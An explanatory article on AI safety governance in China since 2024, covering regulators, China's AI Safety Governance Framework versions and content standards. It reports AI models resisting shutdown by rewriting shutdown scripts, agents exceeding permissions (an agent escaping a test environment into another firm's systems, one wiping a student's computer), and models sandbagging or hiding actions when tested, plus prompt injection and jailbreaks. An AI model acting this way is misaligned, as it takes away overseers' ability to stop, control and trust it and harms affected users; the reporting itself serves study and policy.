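# AI safety research and governance in China since 2024

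## Who works on AI safety in China, and what the word for it covers

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety in China covers research, testing and regulation by government agencies, state think tanks, universities, laboratories and companies. It deals with the harm that AI could do, from leaked data to a system that people can no longer stop. Most of this work is recent. The government's rules for generative AI, which produces text or images on request, date from July 2023. An explicit scenario of AI escaping human control first appeared in an official safety framework in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). By December 2026, China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

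### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese phrase for AI safety covers both. English-speaking specialists usually distinguish the two. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, defines safety as protection against the broad harm that AI systems could cause through accidents or misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves against attack. Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" where a Chinese text leaves the meaning open, and the translator uses the same form in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

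The ambiguity often does little harm. In March 2026 China's national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned the public about OpenClaw, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. One danger was prompt injection, in which the agent reads instructions that someone has hidden in a web page, mistakes them for its user's, and leaks the user's data. This is a security problem because there is an attacker, and a safety problem because the agent does something its user never wanted. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, CNCERT also listed cases without an attacker, in which the agent misreads its user's request. A week later the Ministry of State Security, the country's intelligence service, published guidance on the agent titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social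 network RedNote.

The two English words stop being interchangeable when the subject is politics. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) tested three Chinese chatbots. Asked about the democratisation process in Taiwan, a model from Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) replied that there was no such thing. This was a safe answer under that year's Chinese standards, which require developers to guard against 31 risks. First on the list are violations of "core socialist values", which include "undermining national unity". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Taiwanese democratisation as a threat to national unity.

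Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found a very different failure in a model from the company DeepSeek. The model avoided being switched off by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. These figures are uncertain because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. The word *anquan* covers both this fault and departures from the official line, although a developer could fix the fault without changing what the model writes about Taiwan, and a model that always follows the official line could still have it.

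Observers disagree about which of these meanings officials have in mind. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, write that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control before late 2022, and that afterwards a growing number of senior academics with close ties to the government began to speak of catastrophic risks. The China Media Project warns against reading too much agreement with foreign researchers into this, since every model that a company launches legally still has to pass the political tests. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from HRIC, an advocacy group for human rights in China, cites newer research in which political requirements have a growing place in technical standards for generative AI. The two accounts are compatible, because officials have added new dangers to *anquan* while keeping the political one. To understand what a Chinese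 document means by the word, readers have to look at which risks its drafters list and what they ask developers to do about them.

### Frontier AI, alignment, loss of control and open weights

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and which models count changes quickly. In its 2024 survey, Concordia AI gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of models capable enough to count. In its November 2026 test, it compared DeepSeek's model with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol, all several generations newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Some researchers, including Concordia AI, also count narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering.

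*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour, so it can learn an aim close to the intended one that differs in cases nobody checked. A common example is reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing it. Concordia AI saw a mild tendency towards reward hacking in the DeepSeek model, which sometimes searched for the answers directly or probed the test environment for weaknesses.

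*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The rewritten shutdown scripts are a small laboratory version of it. For actual loss of control, a system would also need to be able to copy itself to other machines, improve itself and act covertly over a long period. Testers look for these abilities separately, and Concordia AI found all three limited in the DeepSeek model.

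Many people in China find the idea remote. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), the journalist Lily Kuo describes a widespread trust that the state could stop a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting the internet and arresting those responsible. China's leaders use more cautious language. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and repeated the point in Washington in September. But Lee notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that neither China nor the United States agreed there to slow anything down.

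An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the leading Chinese developers release at least some models this way. A developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. If the guardrails are filters around the company's own online service, they are not included in the download, and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. In the DeepSeek test, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used adaptive jailbreaks, which are prompts they kept adjusting until the model broke its rules. Adding such guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, depending on the type of risk.

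### Who can bind a developer

Many Chinese institutions have a say in AI safety, but only a few can compel companies to act. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, data and AI, has the most power to do so. A company that wants to launch a generative AI model in China must first file it with the CAC and meet the agency's standards. Singer and Sheehan report that companies filed 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The CAC also writes regulations, usually with other agencies. In April 2026, it and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the regulation as softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children.

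Sources differ on which party body oversees the CAC. The China Media Project places it directly under the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, while Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* places it under the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Much of the confusion comes from the overlapping posts of Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018 and also runs the commission's general office and serves as a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. Either way, the agency with the most power over AI models grew out of efforts to control online information, which helps explain the order of the 31 risks.

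National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts most Chinese AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance. It cannot punish anyone, but its texts matter because the CAC can hold companies to them when they file. In 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, and the list of its leaders, which Concordia AI published, illustrates how small this field is. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, an industry ministry think tank, a Ministry of Public Security research institute and a state centre that evaluates information technology security.

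The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates the technology industry and has authority over industrial policy and technical standards. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has no such authority. It invites companies to register their models for a round of safety tests, runs the tests in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. A state-led benchmark for AI models is also being developed. It addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

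The Ministry of Science and Technology once led the field. It coordinated the national AI plan of 2017, when the CAC played a marginal part, but lost the lead after 2020 as recommendation algorithms came to shape what hundreds of millions of people read and watched. It still funds research, and its vice-ministers have represented China at international safety summits. The Ministry of State Security's role has grown. It handles intelligence and threats to the state and has the powers of a security service, but on AI it has so far been most visible through public warnings. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports.

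The revised Cybersecurity Law of late 2025 has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the clause brought no new legal requirements.

Most of the technical knowledge lies outside the ministries. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds models and studies their dangers. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in February 2025, is led by Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Tsinghua University in Beijing has several relevant groups, and one of its professors, Xue Lan, chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. Peking University, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University have groups that publish regularly on the safety of large models. Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA),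 a network that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes but does no testing itself. All of these institutions can advise and publish, but none has the power to delay a model's release.

Asia Society describes the result as an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with power. It finds the same gap in the United States. In China, this means that an agency with full powers can subject a company to detailed checks on political content, but no single agency has both the skill and the mandate to judge whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

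Companies decide what goes into training, which tests to run beyond the compulsory ones and whether to release the weights. In a review of safety disclosures, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted nine leading developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun (summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Companies also help shape the rules. The China Media Project counts 17 that signed a safety pledge in December 2024, and ten of those contributed to the standards that list the 31 risks.

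### Concordia AI as chronicler and participant

Much of what English-speaking readers know about this field comes from one organisation, Concordia AI, which calls itself a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance. It publishes the State of AI Safety in China reports and a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which covers new rules, papers and statements every few weeks. It also takes part in the field it reports on. It wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, hosts a safety forum at the yearly World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, sells advice, and runs a platform that scores released models for risk.

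DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the organisation's test. The two sides fixed the payment in advance, whatever the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. These terms are sensible, and the published results include some that are unfavourable to DeepSeek. But an organisation that hopes for more such contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The organisation is also reporting on its own work when it covers the Shanghai framework.

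Anyone who reads Chinese can check its dates and its summaries of documents against the originals. Its judgments about how well the field is doing call for more caution. In 2024 it concluded that the leading groups were likely to produce high-quality work, mainly because their senior researchers had won conference prizes or ranked high in citation tables. It admitted that these measures were incomplete and slow to reflect change. Other observers provide some check: Singer and Sheehan at the Carnegie Endowment, the more critical China Media Project, and the China AI Bulletin, a newsletter that also works from Chinese primary sources.

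Concordia AI's counts are the best available measure of the field's growth. In the six months before its May 2024 report, it found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. It also named 11 key research groups, each with at least one senior researcher who had guided three or more such papers. The July 2026 edition lists 57 papers for April 2026 alone and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Comparing a single month with a monthly average is imperfect, but the rise is too large to be explained by the choice of month.

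But papers are a poor guide to funding and jobs. The essayist Nick Corvino, whom EconoTimes cites, wrote in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Charities give them little, foreign non-profits must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and commercial safety firms depend on paying customers. So the growth has been mostly in universities and state-backed laboratories, whose researchers have more to lose from a quarrel with the government than independent critics do.

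### Dates from 2023 to late 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The CAC and six other bodies issue interim rules for generative AI services | Singer and Sheehan |
| October 2023 | China presents its Global AI Governance Initiative | Singer and Sheehan |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain | Concordia AI |
| May 2024 | Chinese and American officials hold their first talks on AI, in Geneva | Asia Society |
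| July 2024 | The Communist Party's Third Plenum calls for a system of AI safety supervision | Singer and Sheehan |
| September 2024 | TC260 publishes the first AI Safety Governance Framework | Asia Society |
| December 2024 | Leading Chinese AI companies sign safety commitments | China Media Project |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance begin work | Asia Society |
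| July 2025 | China releases its Global AI Governance Action Plan; the Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its risk framework | Asia Society |
| September 2025 | TC260 publishes version 2.0 of the national framework | Asia Society |
| Late 2025 | The revised Cybersecurity Law gains a clause on AI | Concordia AI |
| April 2026 | Five agencies issue a regulation on AI companions | Concordia AI |
| May 2026 | The CAC and other bodies issue guidelines on AI agents | The Straits Times |
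| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; China announces an AI dialogue | Asia Society |
| July 2026 | Xi attends WAIC for the first time | Concordia AI |
| September 2026 | TC260 publishes version 3.0 of the national framework | Concordia AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on a channel for AI incidents | Lee |
| October 2026 | New Chinese export controls on AI come under debate | Concordia AI |
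| November 2026 | Concordia AI publishes the test that DeepSeek commissioned | Concordia AI |

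## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's official catalogue of AI risks, with advice on how to address them. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work, and TC260 involved state institutes, universities and companies. The main drafters of version 3.0 included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data centre, according to the official notice in state news agency Xinhua's (新华网) *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

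The framework is not legally binding. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox". However, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee companies. TC260 also turns parts of the framework into technical standards.

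### How the framework is built

All three versions follow the same structure. They sort risks into classes, list technical countermeasures under matching headings, and then set out governance measures such as laws, testing systems and international cooperation. They end with safety guidelines, which version 1.0 divided into advice for developers, service providers and users. Since version 2.0, the guidelines have followed the stages of a system's life, from research to everyday use.

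TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes most of its 26 risks in a short paragraph and responds to each with a general instruction. For example, its "real-world risks" include the possibility that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. One countermeasure, in the part on data, is for developers to keep sensitive material from these fields out of the training data. Another, in the part on real-world risks, is to get better at tracing what customers finally use a system for. Both are sensible, but each is only a sentence long, and neither includes a test developers could use to decide when the data is clean enough.

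The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has three classes of risk. It explains them by treating AI as a technology with defects, as a tool that people can misuse, and as an imitation of human intelligence that changes the society around it.

| Class | Where the harm comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | Hallucinations; poisoned training data; backdoors in software components |
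| Application | Errors, misuse and attacks when people put AI to use | An agent exceeding its permissions; a robot injuring someone; automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Effects on society, the environment and ethics | Falling demand for labour; pressure on electricity and water; AI escaping human control |

The list covers both safety and security, as the word *anquan* does. One of the inherent risks is that "certain countries" will cut off the supply of chips and software, which is more a complaint about American export controls than a flaw in the technology. Version 1.0 also lists risks to "ideological security" and cognitive warfare, the use of AI to spread propaganda and interfere in another country's politics.

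Version 1.0, from 2024, had only the inherent and application classes. Geopolitechs says it had all three, but the official text puts the social effects of AI under "ethical risks", at the end of the application class. That group also covers discrimination and changing views on employment. Its last entry, a single sentence, presents loss of control as a distant risk, with AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" by acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from humans.

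### Version 2.0: weapons, work and the emergency stop

A year later the drafters wrote that progress had gone "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that they pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to small but capable open-source models that made AI much easier to deploy. They also created the derivative class of risks.

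Most entries in the new class concern everyday life. Version 1.0 mentioned work only in a vague sentence about changing industries and attitudes. Version 2.0 states much more bluntly that as capital, technology and data gain importance, labour loses value and demand for traditional labour falls sharply. Other entries cover the electricity, land and water that data centres consume, users' emotional dependence on human-like chatbots, and the loss of people's ability to study and create independently.

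The entry on weapons in version 2.0 explains how the danger arises, where the earlier version only warned about misuse. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means that the model looks up documents while it answers. Extremists could use both to learn how to build a weapon. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes countermeasures from version 2.0, including the old instruction to exclude sensitive data from training. This limits what a model learns but not what it looks up afterwards, although version 2.0 names retrieval as part of the problem.

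Version 2.0 added a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing the loss of human control over AI. A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first, requiring that people keep the final authority to decide at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters suggested "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes badly wrong. The description of the danger hardly changed. Version 2.0 still lists AI acquiring external resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and struggling with humanity for control, but now says a sudden leap in intelligence could lead to them.

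Chinese commentators considered this a large step. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" from preventing individual risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it brought existential risks into policy. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, though, where sharp criticism of a CAC project would be surprising. Sheehan and Singer are more reserved and expect political content to remain the top priority in China's binding rules, although the guidance now covers nearly thirty risks.

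### Version 3.0: systems that act

The preface to version 3.0 describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. Most of the new material follows from this shift. Agents, embodied AI (AI that controls a robot, a vehicle or another machine) and the effect of AI on cybersecurity now have their own sections.

The most striking change is in the first group of inherent risks, next to hallucinations, where TC260 writes that a model pursuing a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed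 worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The framework does not name any model. The last example closely resembles an incident of July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into another company's system. A United Nations scientific panel reviewed the case a week after version 3.0 came out, according to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) by the local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电.

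The framework now treats part of what it once predicted as a present defect of models. The more distant possibility, AI escaping human control altogether, remains in the derivative class. This arrangement is better than the one in version 1.0 because engineers can test whether a model tampers with a shutdown script, but can do little with the word "self-aware". Such tampering also complicates the remedies of 2025, since a one-click stop works only if the system cannot reach the mechanism behind the button. Tests are likewise less reliable when a model behaves differently under examination. The framework acknowledges in the same box that such behaviour challenges the ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests.

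The framework's treatment of cyberattacks changed in a similar way. Version 1.0 describes people using AI to find weaknesses, crack passwords and write phishing emails. Version 3.0 says this danger has grown, since attackers can now give orders in everyday language and defences that rely on fixed rules may fail. It also adds an entry for attacks that nobody ordered, in which an agent with a legitimate task finds that breaking into a system would help and does so. At worst, it says, this could cause a large-scale incident without any warning.

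The framework lists four problems with embodied AI. Attackers or poor light can fool a machine's sensors. Errors in the model or the hardware can injure people. Users may trust or depend on a machine because it seems human. Where many machines work together, as in a warehouse or a drone fleet, one failure can spread to the rest. Separating these problems from those of software agents is also practical because Chinese courts treat the two differently. The Supreme People's Court holds providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, while the standard for embodied AI is stricter (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

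The preface also warns about recursive self-improvement. It says AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress, and calls for vigilance about whether the pace and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. This is unusually direct for an official Chinese text, but it is only a warning. The chapter on principles calls for research into common rules on catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that such rules do not exist yet. The same paragraph describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority".

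### The grading rule

Regulators need to grade risks, as well as list them, to decide how strict to be. Version 1.0 mentioned grading only as an idea. Version 2.0 introduced a rule that assigns one of five levels based on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and says safety measures should match the grade.

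Two invented systems can illustrate the rule. The grades are this example's own, and TC260 has published neither.

- A town library runs a chatbot that recommends novels. The scenario is harmless, because a bad recommendation costs a reader an evening at most. The chatbot answers questions but cannot act. A few thousand people use it. This is a low risk, and light measures would do, such as a notice that the reader is talking to a machine.
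- An electricity company lets an agent redirect power across several provinces without asking an operator. A mistake could cut off hospitals, the agent plans and acts by itself, and tens of millions of people depend on the grid. This is at least a major risk, and a cautious regulator could defend the highest grade.

Real systems will often fall somewhere between these. A medical chatbot with modest abilities and ten million users combines a sensitive scenario and a large scale with a low level of intelligence, so two officials could easily grade it differently. Sheehan and Singer find the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own field. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

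The rule has a weakness that matters for frontier AI, because scenario and scale depend on how a product is used. A powerful model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory has few users and no public application, so only its level of intelligence would raise its grade. Yet recursive self-improvement would begin inside such a laboratory. An open-weight model is also hard to grade at release, since nobody knows yet who will use it or for what. For its own releases, DeepSeek instead compares a new model's risk with that of the strongest existing models, according to 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

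### The appendix on agents

Version 3.0 has three appendices, on grading, managing the risks of agents, and trustworthy AI. The agent appendix takes up nine pages in Chinese, about three times as many as the grading appendix, and covers an agent's whole life cycle. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an article on the technology site Huxiu, lists the stages as design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and retirement.

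These stages fit together with four kinds of agent risk in the main text, which concern identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tools, and memory. Huxiu's own example is a user who asks an agent to book a flight to Shanghai for no more than 5,000 yuan. To do this the agent has to read a calendar, compare prices, log in to a booking system and pay. At almost every step something different can go wrong:

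- **Design and deployment.** The developer gives the agent access to the user's whole bank account, when a spending limit of 5,000 yuan would have been enough.
- **Instructions and planning.** The agent misunderstands which week the user meant, or a hidden instruction on a travel site gives it a new goal.
- **Tools.** A manipulated plug-in returns false prices, and the agent acts on them.
- **Memory and output.** The agent stores a passport number and later reveals it, or an attacker plants a false preference that affects the next trip.
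- **Retirement.** The user stops using the agent, but its login and payment details still work.

Dividing the problem up this way is useful because no single safeguard covers all of it. Training the model to behave well may help with planning, but it will not cancel an old password. Huxiu describes alignment as a soft limit. A hard limit requires a separate program that checks every action beforehand, and blocks it or asks a person if the agent lacks permission. When one agent passes work on to another, the second should never have more rights than the first. National guidelines from May 2026, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first of their kind in China, also require agents to stay within what the user has authorised.

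An incident from Tsinghua University shows why the difference between soft and hard limits matters. A student of Professor Xu Ke asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. Xu described the incident at a computing conference in October 2026, according to *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026). The agent evidently had access to the computer, so little more than the wording of the request restricted it to the sandbox. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, said at the same event that it is hard to draw a precise boundary with words because agents work in natural language, which is ambiguous.

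Another speaker there proposed four prohibitions. An agent may plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it must not rewrite its final goals, approve its own upgrades, give itself more resources or widen its own permissions. These prohibitions are easier to turn into tests than most of the framework's language, although they leave open who is responsible when an agent breaks them. Yu Rui, a researcher at a Ministry of Public Security institute, said that liability has to fall on the people and organisations behind the agent. Huxiu considers liability the least developed part of the system.

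### Open models in three versions

The misuse of open models is a good test of the framework, because any serious countermeasure would affect most of the leading Chinese developers.

Version 1.0 addresses the subject only indirectly. TC260 notes that many developers build applications by adapting an existing foundation model, so a flaw in that model can spread to those applications. This is a risk of accidents and weak security, and the entry does not mention anyone changing a model on purpose. The two countermeasures for that group of risks cover tampering while a model runs and sensitive data in its answers, but neither deals with inherited flaws.

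Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese text to discuss the risks of open weights. It warns that models can inherit flaws from the open foundation models they are built on, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". As a technical response, it recommends that developers better assess how flaws spread from foundation models. Sheehan and Singer rightly call this unsatisfying, because such an assessment would not stop a criminal who deliberately trains a malicious model.

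By version 3.0, the framework accurately states that users of an open model can remove, weaken or bypass its safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models on safety grounds, saying that one company designs the safety rules by itself, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. The comparison is fair, and convenient for Chinese companies. But an outside audit could make up for much of a closed model's secrecy, whereas a developer cannot take back an open model after releasing it.

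The response now includes better management of the open-source ecosystem and a list of prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to the television interview with Wen in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This at least addresses deliberate misuse, but it will have little effect on the people who worry the drafters most, since a document that isn't mandatory even for companies will not deter someone planning a cyberattack. The prohibitions also apply only after a model has been released.

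Testing is another gap. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC data centre that helped draft version 3.0, said China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China National Radio. Without such tests, it is hard to know whether a model is fit for release.

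The measure that best suits open models is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which TC260 has recommended since 2024, though for another purpose. A user who removes the guardrails from a model trained this way gets access to less dangerous knowledge. Users with the necessary data and skill can train the missing knowledge back in, but the measure takes effect before release and stays with every copy. The countermeasures written for open models have improved from version to version, but they still fall short of the risk the framework describes.

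### A manual for China or a message abroad

Observers disagree about whether the framework is mainly for foreigners or for Chinese agencies and companies. Its passages on loss of control may be diplomacy if the audience is mainly foreign, but they are more likely to turn into standards if it is Chinese.

Sheehan and Singer, writing in October 2025, thought version 2.0 was meant mainly for a domestic audience. Their best evidence is that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content are now in force. They also note that China released version 2.0 at its own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week, where it presented a different initiative. According to Geopolitechs, there is also a bureaucratic motive, because the CAC has become cautious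 about issuing new binding rules and a yearly update lets it keep its influence without them.

Some evidence also suggests that the framework is meant for a foreign audience. Every version has an official English text. Version 1.0 opens with the aim of implementing China's Global AI Governance Initiative and building consensus among governments and international organisations. The announcement of version 2.0 referred to cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, and Hong presented that version as a "China solution" for global governance. Sheehan and Singer accept part of these arguments. They think China wants to lead by example but is not preparing any particular international agreement.

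Version 3.0 focuses more on international cooperation. It gives a role to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the international body that China proposed in 2025. Some of its principles follow, almost phrase by phrase, a speech Xi gave in July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI, quotes Xi's call for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Version 3.0 includes all of these. It came out less than two weeks before Xi met Trump in Washington, and Concordia AI put the meeting in the headline of its report on the framework.

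This evidence is weaker than it looks. The cybersecurity week takes place every September, regardless of when the president travels. A Chinese committee also has a good domestic reason to repeat Xi's words, which is to show other officials that the subject has his approval. And the passage blaming "certain countries" for cutting off chips would be odd in a text meant to win over Washington. Sheehan and Singer's reading therefore still fits best, though diplomacy plays a larger part than they saw in 2025.

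In May 2026 a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* cited version 2.0 as a sign that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but thought the leadership had not yet made up its mind about the issue.

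## How guidance becomes standards and law

The AI Safety Governance Framework changes what companies do only when TC260 or a government agency turns parts of it into something stricter. China has several kinds of stricter document, and the consequences of ignoring one range from minor to having a product kept off the market.

### From framework to statute

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who must comply | Example |
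|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | TC260 | Nobody | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Technical document or practice guide | TC260 | Nobody directly | Emergency response guide of 2025 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State standards agencies | Nobody by law, but in practice companies that file a model | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI services |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State standards agencies | Everyone whose product or service it covers | GB 45438-2025 on labelling |
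| Departmental rule | The CAC and other ministries | Companies and people within its scope | Interim measures on generative AI |
| Statute | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone, including government agencies | Cybersecurity Law |

GB stands for *guobiao*, "national standard", and the T for *tuijian*, "recommended". Companies must follow a GB standard, while the state only encourages them to follow a GB/T standard. TC260 can publish technical documents and practice guides more quickly than either, and it has used them to try out requirements that later became national standards.

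The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are a departmental rule, which is law, but of low rank. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in the prosecutors' newspaper Procuratorate Daily (*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, 2026), explains that a court can use the measures to judge how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct basis for finding that the company infringed a copyright.

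A recommended standard can matter much more than its voluntary status suggests. Article 17 of the interim measures requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and SESEC notes that TC260 wrote its basic requirements to define what that assessment involves. A company files its model with the CAC and submits the assessment results, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The authorities then get access to the model and run their own tests. No law requires a company to meet the standard, but one that doesn't will struggle to launch. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the May 2024 draft, describes compliance as necessary but not sufficient.

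This arrangement covers only services for the public, so a laboratory that keeps a model for its own staff has nothing to file.

### The basic requirements in numbers

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document with the number TC260-003, came out in February 2024. Its successor, the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The two agencies issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Both texts contain the same list of 31 risks in five groups:

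- **Core socialist values (8 risks):** subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits.
- **Discrimination (9):** by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other traits.
- **Commercial violations (5):** among them breaches of intellectual property, trade secrets and fair competition.
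- **Other people's rights (7):** among them physical and mental health, likeness, reputation and privacy.
- **Special services (2):** inaccurate or unhelpful answers where more is at stake, as in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure.

A company first checks each source of training data and may not use it if more than 5 percent of its material is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly meaning that it falls under the first four groups. The company then filters the remaining data. After that, people inspect at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96 percent must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of what it checks must be clean.

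The finished model is tested on three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and customs, and on gender, age and health. This third bank is meant to prevent developers from making a model safe in the easiest way, which is to have it refuse everything that sounds sensitive.

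An invented chatbot shows how the thresholds work together. Its developer draws random samples of the minimum size and tests three successive versions.

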